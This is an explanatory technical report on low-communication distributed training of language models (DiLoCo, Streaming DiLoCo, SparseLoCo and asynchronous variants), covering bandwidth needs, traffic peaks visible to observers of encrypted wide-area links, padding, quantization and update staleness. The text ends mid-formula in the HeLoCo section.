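# Low-communication distributed training and what its wide-area traffic exposes

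## What passes between sites when one model is trained in several places

Low-communication distributed training trains one artificial intelligence model at several sites that exchange updates rarely, or in small pieces, instead of at every step. A site is a data center, or a group of chips with fast internal links, that holds a full copy of the model; research papers also call it a worker, replica, island or learner. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method, in which sites synchronize only once every few hundred steps.

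The updates cross a wide-area link, often over an outside carrier's fiber, and a careful operator encrypts them. Encryption hides the numbers inside an update, but an observer can still see that an update is moving, when it started, and roughly how big it is. Anyone planning such a link needs to know what the traffic reveals, what it takes to hide it, and what happens to the training run when the link slows down or fails. Researchers have published few direct studies of this traffic, so many of the answers rest on calculation or on inference from related fields.

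### One step of training

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, plus fixed arithmetic that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the numbers. In each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, score how wrong its predictions were (the score is the loss), and then work backward to find how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Those rates of change, one per parameter, make up the gradient. An optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form:

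$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. A large run repeats this update many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the count at about 235,000 for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters.

To get through that much work, developers run many copies of the model side by side. In data-parallel training, the standard method, each of $M$ copies computes a gradient $g_m$ on its own share of the batch, and all of them average the results before any copy updates:

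$$g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m$$

Every copy of the model begins the step with the same parameters and applies the same averaged gradient, so the copies are still identical when the step ends. Most optimizers also keep running records of past gradients, but each site can compute the same records from the shared average, so the sites only need to exchange gradients.

A gradient holds one number per parameter, so it is about as big as the model, however much text went into the batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes the common arrangement in which sites form a ring and pass partial sums around it, with each neighboring pair exchanging roughly one model's worth of data in each direction per step. In a hypothetical reference run, a model of 100 billion parameters trains at two sites with 10-second steps. At two bytes per number, each site sends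 the other 200 gigabytes per step, an average of 160 gigabits per second each way throughout training.

A bigger batch lowers the average rate on the link, because each step takes longer but produces a gradient of the same size. Beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the gradient. For a hypothetical run drawing 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI extrapolated a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens (word pieces). At that size the run would need about 1.8 million updates, each taking less than five seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Once the batch has reached that limit, adding chips shortens the steps, so the link has to carry the same gradient in less time.

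Within a site, developers also divide the model itself among chips, which exchange intermediate results many times per step. This traffic is sensitive to delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Meta keep it inside one building or one zone of a building and let only the averaging of gradients cross between buildings. (GPUs are the processors that do most AI training.) DiLoCo and related methods change only the traffic between full copies of the model.

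### Why developers spread a run over several sites

Electricity is the most commonly cited reason for training one model at several sites. Epoch AI cites projections that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce, and reports that requests to connect loads above 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Its worked example avoids the problem by placing data centers beside 23 existing gas plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and joining them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Shah and Blier (2026) note in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* that permits also limit single sites and that some training data cannot legally be moved. Both work for the DoubleZero Foundation, which is behind a wide-area network of the kind they recommend.

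Space is a constraint even on a single campus. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings.

Training across sites can also make use of chips that are already scattered. *CrossPipe* (2025), which presents a scheduling method for training across data centers, notes that a cloud customer often cannot get a large block of GPUs in one region. Cloud schedulers still usually tie each job to a single region, according to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026), which argues for pooling regions to cut waiting times. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) extends the idea to underused GPUs at many separate institutions. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, presents Google's newest method partly as a way to use idle chips wherever they are in the company's fleet.

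Large developers have reasons not to split their runs: separate sites need separate permits, the engineering is harder, and more links can break. Epoch AI expects companies to build the biggest single campuses they can and to decentralize only when they run out of alternatives. So far they still have alternatives, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

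### How a long link differs from a short one

Inside a data center, chips exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the open internet, lists the assumptions behind centralized training: a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and one owner whose hardware fails only occasionally. Delays grow quickly with distance. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's cluster, a message to a GPU in a neighboring building takes 30 times as long as one to a GPU in the same rack. Shah and Blier put the delay across a wide-area network at tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

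The time to move one message has two parts:

$$T = \frac{S}{B} + \frac{D}{v}$$

The time to send a message between sites is its size $S$ divided by the bandwidth $B$, plus the distance $D$ divided by the speed of light in fiber $v$, about 200,000 kilometers per second. For the reference run's 200 gigabytes on a 400-gigabit-per-second link over 1,000 kilometers, the first term is 4 seconds and the second is 5 milliseconds, so bandwidth determines nearly all of the transfer time.

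Delay also limits training when the sites trade many small messages and wait for each. Training software normally sends a gradient in pieces of 1 to 100 megabytes, so that sending can begin before the backward calculation has finished. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated this for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, split between two sites with 8,192 GPUs in total. Below 10 kilometers, almost all the sending overlapped with computing. At 1,000 kilometers, training took about 26 times as long as at 300 meters with Nvidia's H100 chips, and about 4 times as long with the older and slower A100. In a smaller configuration, doubling the bandwidth raised the overlap by 0.66% at most, so delay was the obstacle. The researchers work for Corning, a fiber manufacturer, and their model reduces each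 site to a single node, so the results are better evidence that distance slows training than of how much it does.

Epoch AI reached a much better result over nearly five times the distance, probably because its sites wait less often. In its design, the gradients travel around the ring once per step, which takes 24 milliseconds, compared with nearly five seconds of computing. The design also assumes a link of 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

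Few others could order such a link. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay could carry the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards, in just under a second. It also calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one update of DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days and the full run 5,000 years. Low-communication methods are for the wide range of connection speeds between home internet and private fiber. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can supply.

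Long links also fail differently from links inside a cluster, though few figures are available. Inside a cluster, the operator owns every cable and can count the faults. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, network switches and cables caused 36 of the unexpected interruptions, or 5.3%. The training literature mostly describes wide-area links without measuring how often they fail. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* describes real wide-area networks as slow and unreliable, and says the institutions at either end sit behind firewalls that no single operator controls. Shah and Blier mention that links sometimes fail, but treat reliability as largely outside their scope. In data-parallel training, every copy of the model needs every other copy's gradient before it can finish a step, so one slow or broken link holds up all the sites.

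### What an observer on the path can see

The usual protection for traffic between two sites is an encrypted tunnel. A gateway at the edge of the first site encrypts each entire outgoing packet and puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the gateway at the second site. The second gateway decrypts the contents and forwards the original packet. IPsec is the standard set of protocols for this.

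Suppose someone watches the carrier's path between the gateways. This observer sees each packet's size, timing, direction and the addresses at both ends. The observer only watches, with no access to either site and no keys to decrypt the content. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) defines traffic analysis as inference from the presence, amount, direction, timing, packet size or frequency of traffic, even when the traffic is encrypted. It reserves "observer" for a party with at least tacit permission to be there, such as the carrier, and calls an unauthorized listener an eavesdropper. Both would see the same packets on this link, so "observer" can cover both here.

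The layer at which the operator encrypts traffic affects what an observer can see. If the operator encrypts only the contents of each connection, an observer can still read the addresses of individual machines. An encrypted tunnel between gateways reveals only the gateways' addresses and combines all the connections into one flow.

The closest research is on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) starts from the same situation, in which the devices encrypt the model parameters but an observer can still see packet sizes, directions and the time between packets.

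### Padding, bursts and steady streams

The standard countermeasure is padding. The US standards agency NIST defines it in *Traffic Flow Confidentiality (TFC) Padding* as dummy data that obscures the length and frequency of traffic sent through IPsec. *AGGFRAG Mode / IP-TFS (RFC 9347)*, from the widely used IPsec program strongSwan, explains that the older form fills each packet up to a fixed size. That does little for bulk transfers, because their packets are mostly full already and an observer can still count and time them.

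Constant-rate padding goes further by sending fixed-size packets at a fixed rate at all times and filling the gaps with dummy data, so busy and idle periods look alike from outside. Hopps's *Aggregation and Fragmentation Mode for Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* specifies a way to do this within IPsec.

The amount of extra data that padding adds depends on how uneven the real traffic is. One measure of this is the peak-to-mean ratio, a link's highest sending rate divided by its average rate. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second for six minutes of every hour and is otherwise idle averages 1 gigabit per second, so its ratio is 10. An operator who padded the link's traffic to a constant 10 gigabits per second would send ten times as much data as the training needs.

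The term "low-communication" refers to the total volume of traffic and doesn't specify how that traffic is spread over time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) points out that DiLoCo divides the total by the number of steps between exchanges but does not lower the peak. In the reference run, one exchange every 100 steps reduces the average rate from 160 gigabits per second to about 1.6. But if each site sends its 200 gigabytes all at once, within the length of a single step, it still needs a 160-gigabit-per-second link, which then sits idle for a quarter of an hour. The peak-to-mean ratio is about 100.

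The sites could instead cut the update into 100 equal pieces and send one per step, roughly as the streaming version of DiLoCo does. If each piece takes the whole step to send, the same volume crosses at a steady 1.6 gigabits per second, and the peak-to-average ratio is close to 1. A link a hundredth as fast is then enough, and constant-rate padding adds almost no traffic. An observer who adds up the bytes over an hour still gets the same total.

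## Synchronizing rarely or in pieces: DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo's sites train independently between exchanges, so a run uses two optimizers. An inner optimizer trains the model within each site, and an outer optimizer combines the sites' work. Streaming DiLoCo keeps both but changes how the data travels between sites.

### One round of DiLoCo

At the start of a round, every site holds the same parameters, $\theta^{(t-H)}$, where $t$ counts inner steps and $H$ is the synchronization interval. Each site trains on its own share of the data for $H$ steps, using AdamW as the inner optimizer. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales each parameter's adjustment by running averages of its past gradients. Those averages stay at the site.

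After $H$ steps the copies have drifted apart. Site $m$ subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with, and the result is its outer gradient:

$$\Delta_m = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}$$

The old value comes first so that the difference behaves like a gradient: an optimizer that subtracts it moves the model toward the place where the site's training led. The outer gradient has one number per parameter, just as an ordinary gradient does. The $M$ sites exchange their outer gradients and average them:

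$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m$$

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract $\Delta$ from the old parameters, which sets the model to the plain average of the sites' copies. That is Federated Averaging, the standard method in federated learning. Douillard and colleagues tried it in 2023 and got poor results. They did best with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum $v$ of past outer gradients and moves partly in its direction. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write the step as

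$$v \leftarrow \beta v + \Delta, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-H)} - \eta_{\text{out}}\,(\Delta + \beta v)$$

with $\beta$ for the momentum and $\eta_{\text{out}}$ for the outer step size. Douillard and colleagues set them to 0.9 and 0.7.

For example, suppose a parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and one site trains it down to 0.90 and the other to 0.94. The outer gradients are then 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. $v$ starts at zero and becomes 0.08. The outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106, which moves the parameter to 0.894, slightly further than either site had taken it. Each site can compute this step itself because both hold the same average, and the next round starts from the result.

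### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues first trained a model of 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight sites then trained it with DiLoCo for another 64,000 steps at $H = 500$, so they communicated only 128 times. The model's final perplexity was 15.02. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Data-parallel training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much.

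A third run used the same amount of computing for eight times as many sequential updates and reached a perplexity of 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo was therefore faster but used computing and data less efficiently. Increasing the number of sites from one to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but increasing it to 64 lowered perplexity only slightly further, to 14.96.

Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 cut the number of exchanges by a factor of twenty and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Starting DiLoCo from random parameters, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, raised perplexity by about 0.1. These results come from models of 60 to 400 million parameters, and the experiments assumed that every site ran at the same speed.

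### Why the burst remains and the sites wait

DiLoCo divides the total traffic volume by $H$ but does not lower the peak, because each site sends nothing until the round ends and then has to send its whole outer gradient at once.

The sites also stop computing during the burst. The next round begins from the merged parameters, and those don't exist until the last of the data has arrived and the outer optimizer has run. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, describe both the averaging and the outer update as being on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the length of the whole job. If a step takes $t_c$ seconds to compute, the outer gradient has size $S$ and the link has bandwidth $B$, the share of time that the chips spend computing is roughly

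$$U = \frac{H\,t_c}{H\,t_c + S/B}$$

In the reference run, each round of plain DiLoCo has 1,000 seconds of computing and 1,600 gigabits to send. A 160-gigabit-per-second link sends this in 10 seconds, so the chips compute 99% of the time. At 16 gigabits per second, they compute 91% of the time. At 1.6 gigabits per second, the average rate for the run, sending takes as long as computing, so an operator who buys a link to match that average leaves the chips idle half the time.

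A real run over the internet had a similar overhead. INTELLECT-1's developers trained the 10-billion-parameter model using DiLoCo with 8-bit outer gradients and up to 14 participants. Sarfi and colleagues cite 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of synchronizing per round, so synchronizing took about 18% of the time. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* that when there are many sites, they all have to wait for the slowest link.

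### Sending the model in fragments

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to DiLoCo, and the one that lowers the peak is to send the model in fragments. A language model is a stack of layers. The researchers divide the layers into groups and give each group $p$ its own offset $t_p$, so that a fragment is due whenever $t - t_p$ is a multiple of $H$. Their example has $H = 100$ and two fragments with offsets of 0 and 50. Applied to the reference run at two bytes per number, the schedule is:

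| Inner step | DiLoCo sends | Streaming DiLoCo sends |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | whole model, 200 GB | fragment 1, 100 GB |
| 150 | nothing | fragment 2, 100 GB |
| 200 | whole model, 200 GB | fragment 1, 100 GB |
| 250 | nothing | fragment 2, 100 GB |

Workers first exchange fragment 2 at step 150 rather than step 50, so that every fragment trains for at least 100 steps before its first exchange. After that, they still exchange each fragment once every 100 steps. The total volume is the same as before, but the bursts are half as big and twice as frequent.

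Using more fragments spreads the traffic more evenly. Douillard and colleagues tried several fragment sizes on a model with 500 million parameters and chose three layers per fragment, because smaller fragments lowered the peak but began to affect learning. At that size, a 24-layer model has eight fragments, and its peak is an eighth of what it would be if the whole model were synchronized at once, assuming equal fragments. A 108-layer model has 36 fragments and synchronizes one every two or three steps. Building each fragment from layers spaced evenly through the model worked slightly better than using adjacent layers.

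All the layers keep training between exchanges. A rival method, FedPart, freezes the layers that are not about to be exchanged. When Douillard and colleagues applied that rule, the loss rose from 2.67 to 3.21. Because all the layers keep training, the sites never hold identical copies of the whole model at the same time, so the researchers had to choose which version to test. The best was a model assembled from the most recently merged fragments, with a loss of 2.67, compared with 2.77 for the copy at a single site.

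The timetable is fixed before training starts. The software relies on this to move the next fragment's outer parameters and momentum from ordinary memory onto each site's chips just before they are needed. Streaming DiLoCo also mentions, without testing it, an extreme version in which sites send randomly chosen parameters in a constant stream, with no bursts.

### Computing while an update travels

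Fragments shorten each wait but don't remove it. Streaming DiLoCo removes most of it by letting the sites compute during the exchange. Suppose that the overlap $\tau$ is five steps. At step 100 each site sends its outer gradient for fragment 1 and goes straight on to step 101, still using its own version of the fragment. At step 105 it needs the average. It applies the outer optimizer to the fragment's last synchronized values, which gives a merged version $\tilde\theta$, and then mixes this with the version that it has been training in the meantime:

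$$\theta_m \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_m + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta$$

If the mixing factor $\alpha$ is 1, the site ignores the other sites. If it is 0, the site discards its local updates to the fragment from the overlap, and if it is 0.5, the site averages the local and synchronized versions of the fragment.

The overlap gives each fragment more time to cross the link, which reduces the bandwidth needed. In the reference run with two fragments, sending a fragment within one 10-second step requires 80 gigabits per second. Spreading the transfer over five steps, or 50 seconds, reduces this to 16 gigabits per second. Distance then hardly matters either, because a delay of a few milliseconds is tiny compared with 50 seconds.

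The danger is that the average is out of date when it arrives, because the model has kept training in the meantime. On the 500-million-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues found that the loss rose by less than 0.2% for overlaps of up to 10 steps. In their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, overlaps longer than five steps gave the chips little extra computing time, so the researchers recommend going no higher than five. Their main experiments used an overlap of one step, so the evidence for longer overlaps comes mostly from the 500-million-parameter model. They also let two sites use different overlaps so that a slower site could merge later, and training tolerated a difference of a few steps.

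An independent test by Koneputugodage and colleagues at the decentralized-training company Pluralis went less well. With no published code to start from, they rebuilt only the overlap, without fragments. Their runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged, meaning that the loss stopped falling and training broke down. A five-step overlap also saved almost no time on links of 100 to 200 megabits per second, because an entire outer gradient of that size, at two bytes per number, takes four minutes to send at 100 megabits per second, and five steps cover only a small part of that time. Google's team always combined overlap with fragments, and the divergence is a warning not to assume that overlap is safe without them.

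Other researchers have tried to overlap communication with a whole round of training. Each outer gradient could then be sent at the average rate, 1.6 gigabits per second in the reference run, without bursts or fragments. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues review two earlier attempts. Delayed DiLoCo applies each average one round late, and the model learns more slowly. Eager DiLoCo also uses last round's outer gradients from the other sites but replaces the site's own share with its newest one. This helps, but each site then applies a slightly different update, and the copies of the model drift apart.

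Their own method, LACCO, alternates between two versions of the parameters, so each site can send one outer gradient while it trains for $H$ steps from the other version. All sites still apply identical updates. LACCO reached a lower loss than either earlier method on models of up to 500 million parameters with up to 16 sites. Nobody has yet shown that it works on models large enough for operators to rent a wide-area link to train them.

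### Four bits per number

The remaining change in Streaming DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data sent. Sites still compute gradients in 32-bit numbers, but they round each value of the outer gradient to four bits before sending it. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so a value can take only a few sizes, each double the one below. The receiving site converts the values back to 32 bits before adding them, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating in the sum.

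Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality at four bits on any model they tried, up to the billion-parameter scale. A later Google team got a similar result in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, where 4-bit integers did about as well as 16-bit numbers on a 2-billion-parameter model. At two bits and one bit, the model's quality fell too far for either to be usable. *DiLoCoX* (2025) gives a general reason to expect such a limit: the error often grows exponentially as the number of bits falls steadily. Because rounding can shrink a 16-bit number by a factor of 16 at most, DiLoCoX first approximates the outer gradient with smaller matrices and then rounds those.

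In the reference run, rounding to four bits cuts each fragment from 100 gigabytes to 25. With two fragments and a five-step overlap, a link of 4 gigabits per second is now enough. Average traffic falls by the same factor, from 1.6 gigabits per second to 0.4, so the peak-to-mean ratio stays at 10. Only fragments and overlap lower that ratio and make the traffic smoother.

### How much bandwidth the full method needs

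Douillard and colleagues simulated how fast a link must be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Each row below adds one change to the row above it, starting from DiLoCo with $H = 100$. Figures are in gigabits per second.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| + fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
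| + overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| + 4-bit outer gradients | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Full Streaming DiLoCo needs less bandwidth as the model grows, whereas plain DiLoCo needs more. A bigger model has more fragments and takes longer per step (4.9 seconds at 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds at 1 billion), so there is more time to send each fragment while computation continues.

These figures come from the paper's appendix. For the same target, a caption in the main text gives rounder figures of 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second for data-parallel training at the three sizes, and 1 to 5 for the full method. The text and the appendix assume different chip efficiencies, 40% and 60% respectively. The simulation leaves out delays inside each site. It supports a bandwidth saving of about a hundredfold or more, but it isn't precise enough to determine exactly how much link capacity an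 operator should order.

The traffic in the bottom row could also be fairly steady. Sending four bits per parameter every 100 steps works out to an average of about 0.8 gigabits per second for the 100-billion-parameter model. A 1.1-gigabit-per-second link would be busy roughly 70% of the time, so constant-rate padding would have to fill only the remaining 30%.

DeepSeek v3 is a harder case because it uses only a small part of its parameters on any one piece of text but has to synchronize all 671 billion. In the simulation, the full method still spent close to 100% of its time computing at 4 gigabits per second, while data-parallel training needed about a terabit per second to do the same.

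### Whether the model is as good

To test quality on real training runs, Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25, 100 and 250 billion tokens, using two sites, $H = 100$ and all three changes. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense.

| Tokens | Loss, data-parallel | Loss, Streaming DiLoCo | HellaSwag, data-parallel | HellaSwag, Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
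| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 53.9% | 54.2% |

The two methods perform almost equally well. Streaming DiLoCo also scored slightly higher on a second test, Piqa, but about two points lower on a third, Arc-Easy, at both 25 and 250 billion tokens.

Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 400 times fewer bits than data-parallel training, a factor of 100 from synchronizing less often and a factor of 4 from rounding 16-bit numbers to 4 bits. This ratio is safer to use than the paper's absolute volumes. The paper lists 441 "terabytes" for data-parallel training on 25 billion tokens and a run time of 109 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but sending 441 terabytes at that speed would take 980 hours. The figures roughly agree only if the unit is terabits, which still leaves them about 12% apart.

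On a different dataset, the loss gap to data-parallel training narrowed as the models grew, from 3.56 against 3.51 at 35 million parameters to 2.26 against 2.25 at 4 billion. Adding sites raised the loss. With four sites, the 1-billion-parameter model finished at 2.73 after 25 billion tokens and 2.47 after 250 billion. These runs used twice the batch size and half as many steps, so they were about twice as fast.

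Loss is an incomplete measure of a model that will be fine-tuned for particular tasks. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) observes that most of the literature compares loss and perplexity, and little of it examines how DiLoCo models perform after fine-tuning.

### Sending only the largest values

Sites can shrink an outer gradient much further by leaving most of it out, but early tests of this hurt the model. When Douillard and colleagues set part of the outer gradient to zero instead of rounding it, the model got significantly worse, especially when they picked the values at random. Sarfi and colleagues saw the same when they sent only the largest values and left the rest of DiLoCo unchanged. They suspect that the outer momentum keeps reinforcing the few large values that were sent until those dominate later updates.

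Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum and gives each site a private record $e_m$ of what it has not yet sent. At the end of a round the site does the following:

$$e_m \leftarrow \beta e_m + \Delta_m, \qquad \hat\Delta_m = Q(\text{Top-}k(e_m)), \qquad e_m \leftarrow e_m - \hat\Delta_m$$

The site adds its new outer gradient to the leftovers from earlier rounds, picks the $k$ largest values in each block of 4,096, rounds them to two bits ($Q$) and sends them. Whatever it doesn't send stays in the record, and the site can send it later, once it has grown large enough. This method, called error feedback, provides much of the effect of momentum, because a direction that keeps recurring builds up in the record. It probably also explains why SparseLoCo can use two bits where Google's team could not, since the rounding error goes back into the record too. SparseLoCo did fail with one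 bit.

Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model at eight sites with $H = 15$:

| Method | Share of values sent | Message size | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 2.79 |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo's message is about a thirtieth the size of DiLoCo's, and its loss is lower. With 2 billion parameters, 16 sites and an interval of 50, its loss was only 0.01 lower than DiLoCo's.

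Positions take up most of a sparse message, because the receiver has to know which values it is getting. At 3.12% density, each position takes 6.6 bits, more than three times as much as the value. The researchers compress the positions with Rice coding, which encodes the gaps between them in codes of varying length. The message length should therefore depend slightly on which values the site picked, whereas a full outer gradient at fixed precision is always the same length. Nobody appears to have measured this variation.

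The saving shrinks at long intervals, because a site that takes more steps between exchanges has to send a larger fraction of its outer gradient. At $H = 100$ on the 512-million-parameter model, SparseLoCo had a loss of 2.96 when it sent 3.12%, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87. It had to send 12.5% to do better, with a loss of 2.85. For the reference run at the same interval and 12.5% density, a message would be about 10 gigabytes by calculation, against 50 gigabytes for a full 4-bit outer gradient. That is a fivefold saving, compared with thirtyfold at short intervals, and it assumes that a density chosen on a small model also works for one 200 times as big.

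Sparse messages work well when a model is synchronized in fragments. Sarfi and colleagues split a 1-billion-parameter model into three parts and sent one part every five steps. This cut the largest message from 35 megabytes to 11.7 without changing the total volume or the final loss.

Sparse messages can also make traffic lopsided. Sites pick different positions, so in the simplest arrangement each site sends its message to all the others instead of passing partial sums around a ring. In one test, 20 participants training a 70-billion-parameter model traded messages through cloud storage, and each exchange took 70 seconds on average. The monitored participant uploaded one message and downloaded everyone else's, at no more than 110 megabits per second up and 500 down.

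*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* notes that Streaming DiLoCo keeps all the sites in lockstep despite its smaller messages. Each site must reach the same inner step before a fragment can be averaged, so one slow site delays the rest and a failed one can halt the run. Asynchronous methods address this problem.

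## Letting sites run at their own pace: asynchronous methods

Suppose the second site in the reference run has older chips and takes 12 seconds per step instead of 10. With plain DiLoCo, each round of 100 steps then lasts 1,200 seconds, and the faster site is idle for 200 of them, a sixth of its time. Streaming DiLoCo's overlap can absorb a delay of a few steps, but not a constant difference in speed, because the slower site falls further behind in every round. Asynchronous methods let each site keep training without waiting for the others.

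### Stale updates

Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024) tried the most direct asynchronous method in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*. A central server holds the current model. Each site trains a copy for $H$ steps and sends back its outer gradient. The server applies it and returns the newest model, and the site starts again. The only pause is a short grace period in which the server checks whether another site is about to finish, so that both can restart from the same model.

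The server's model changes while a site is working. Say one site takes 10 seconds per step and another takes 35, with $H = 100$. The fast site returns outer gradients after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 seconds. The slow site's first one arrives after 3,500 seconds, and by then the server has updated the model three times. Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, define the staleness of an update as

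$$\text{staleness} = t - s$$

where $s$ is the number of updates the server had applied when the site received its copy, and $t$ is the number it has applied when the outer gradient arrives. The slow site's update has a staleness of 3.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on a 20-million-parameter model with four sites of different speeds. They simulated the timings and started from a model that had trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. When the outer optimizer had no momentum, asynchronous training reached a lower perplexity than synchronous training. Nesterov momentum helped both, but it helped synchronous training much more. With it, DiLoCo finished at a perplexity of 41.35 and its asynchronous version at about 44.3.

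When all four sites ran at the same speed, the asynchronous version still finished at 44.27, so slow sites were not the main cause. The remaining difference was that the server applied the four outer gradients one after another instead of averaging them first.

To see why the order matters, suppose all four sites return the same outer gradient $g$ and the momentum so far is $v$. DiLoCo averages the four and takes one outer step, which moves the parameters by

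$$-\eta_{\text{out}}\left[(1+\beta)\,g + \beta^2 v\right]$$

Four separate steps move them by

$$-\eta_{\text{out}}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(g + \beta v_k\right), \qquad v_k = \beta v_{k-1} + g$$

Here $v_k$ is the momentum at the $k$th step, and $v_0 = v$. With $\beta = 0.9$, and leaving out the factor $-\eta_{\text{out}}$, the single step comes to $1.9g + 0.81v$ and the four steps together come to $12.1g + 2.8v$. Each new gradient is added to the momentum, so it moves the model again at every later step. A smaller step size can't fix this, because dividing it by 6.4 brings the gradient's coefficient back to 1.9 but cuts the old momentum's coefficient to 0.44, about half of the single step's 0.81.

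Liu and colleagues tried several existing remedies. Shrinking stale updates, discarding those with a staleness above 10, and estimating what the gradient would have been on the newer model did little to help. Averaging several updates before each outer step worked better but made early training unstable.

Their own remedy has two parts. The first, Delayed Nesterov, applies each outer gradient when it arrives but updates the momentum only once every $N$ arrivals. Each arrival causes a plain step:

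$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_{\text{out}}\,\frac{\Delta_m}{N}$$

At every $N$th arrival, the server also adds the average of the last $N$ outer gradients to the momentum and moves the model by $-\eta_{\text{out}}\beta v$. If $N$ equals the number of sites and all sites finish together, the steps add up to exactly one DiLoCo update.

The second part, Dynamic Local Updates, gives slower sites fewer inner steps. A site half as fast as the fastest takes 50 steps while the fastest takes 100, so both finish at about the same time.

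Together, these brought the 20-million-parameter model to a perplexity of 41.13 with very unequal sites, slightly better than DiLoCo. At 150 million parameters, perplexity was 17.26, against 17.23 for DiLoCo. Liu and colleagues say the precise cause of the momentum problem is still unclear and that they have no proof that their method converges.

A later test was less favorable. *GeoMesh* (2026), which proposes a synchronous method for distant sites, reports training a 150-million-parameter model with both remedies together. The asynchronous run got through its training data in 7.0 hours, compared with 12.0 for DiLoCo and 2.8 for GeoMesh, but it converged worse than DiLoCo. GeoMesh's developers had a rival method to promote, and they had to choose the length of the grace period themselves. Still, the two results conflict on whether the remedies preserve quality, and both come from models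 far smaller than any that would need a wide-area link.

### Correcting an update before applying it

HeLoCo leaves the sites' schedules unchanged and corrects each outer gradient when it arrives. Earlier methods corrected a stale update as a whole. Al Asif and colleagues argue that some parts of a stale update can still be useful while others work against the current model, so they check each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one weight matrix) separately.

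For each tensor $b$, the server measures how well the arriving outer gradient agrees with the outer momentum:

$$c_b = \frac{\Delta_b \cdot v_b}{\lVert\Delta_b\rVert\,\lVert v_b\rVert}$$

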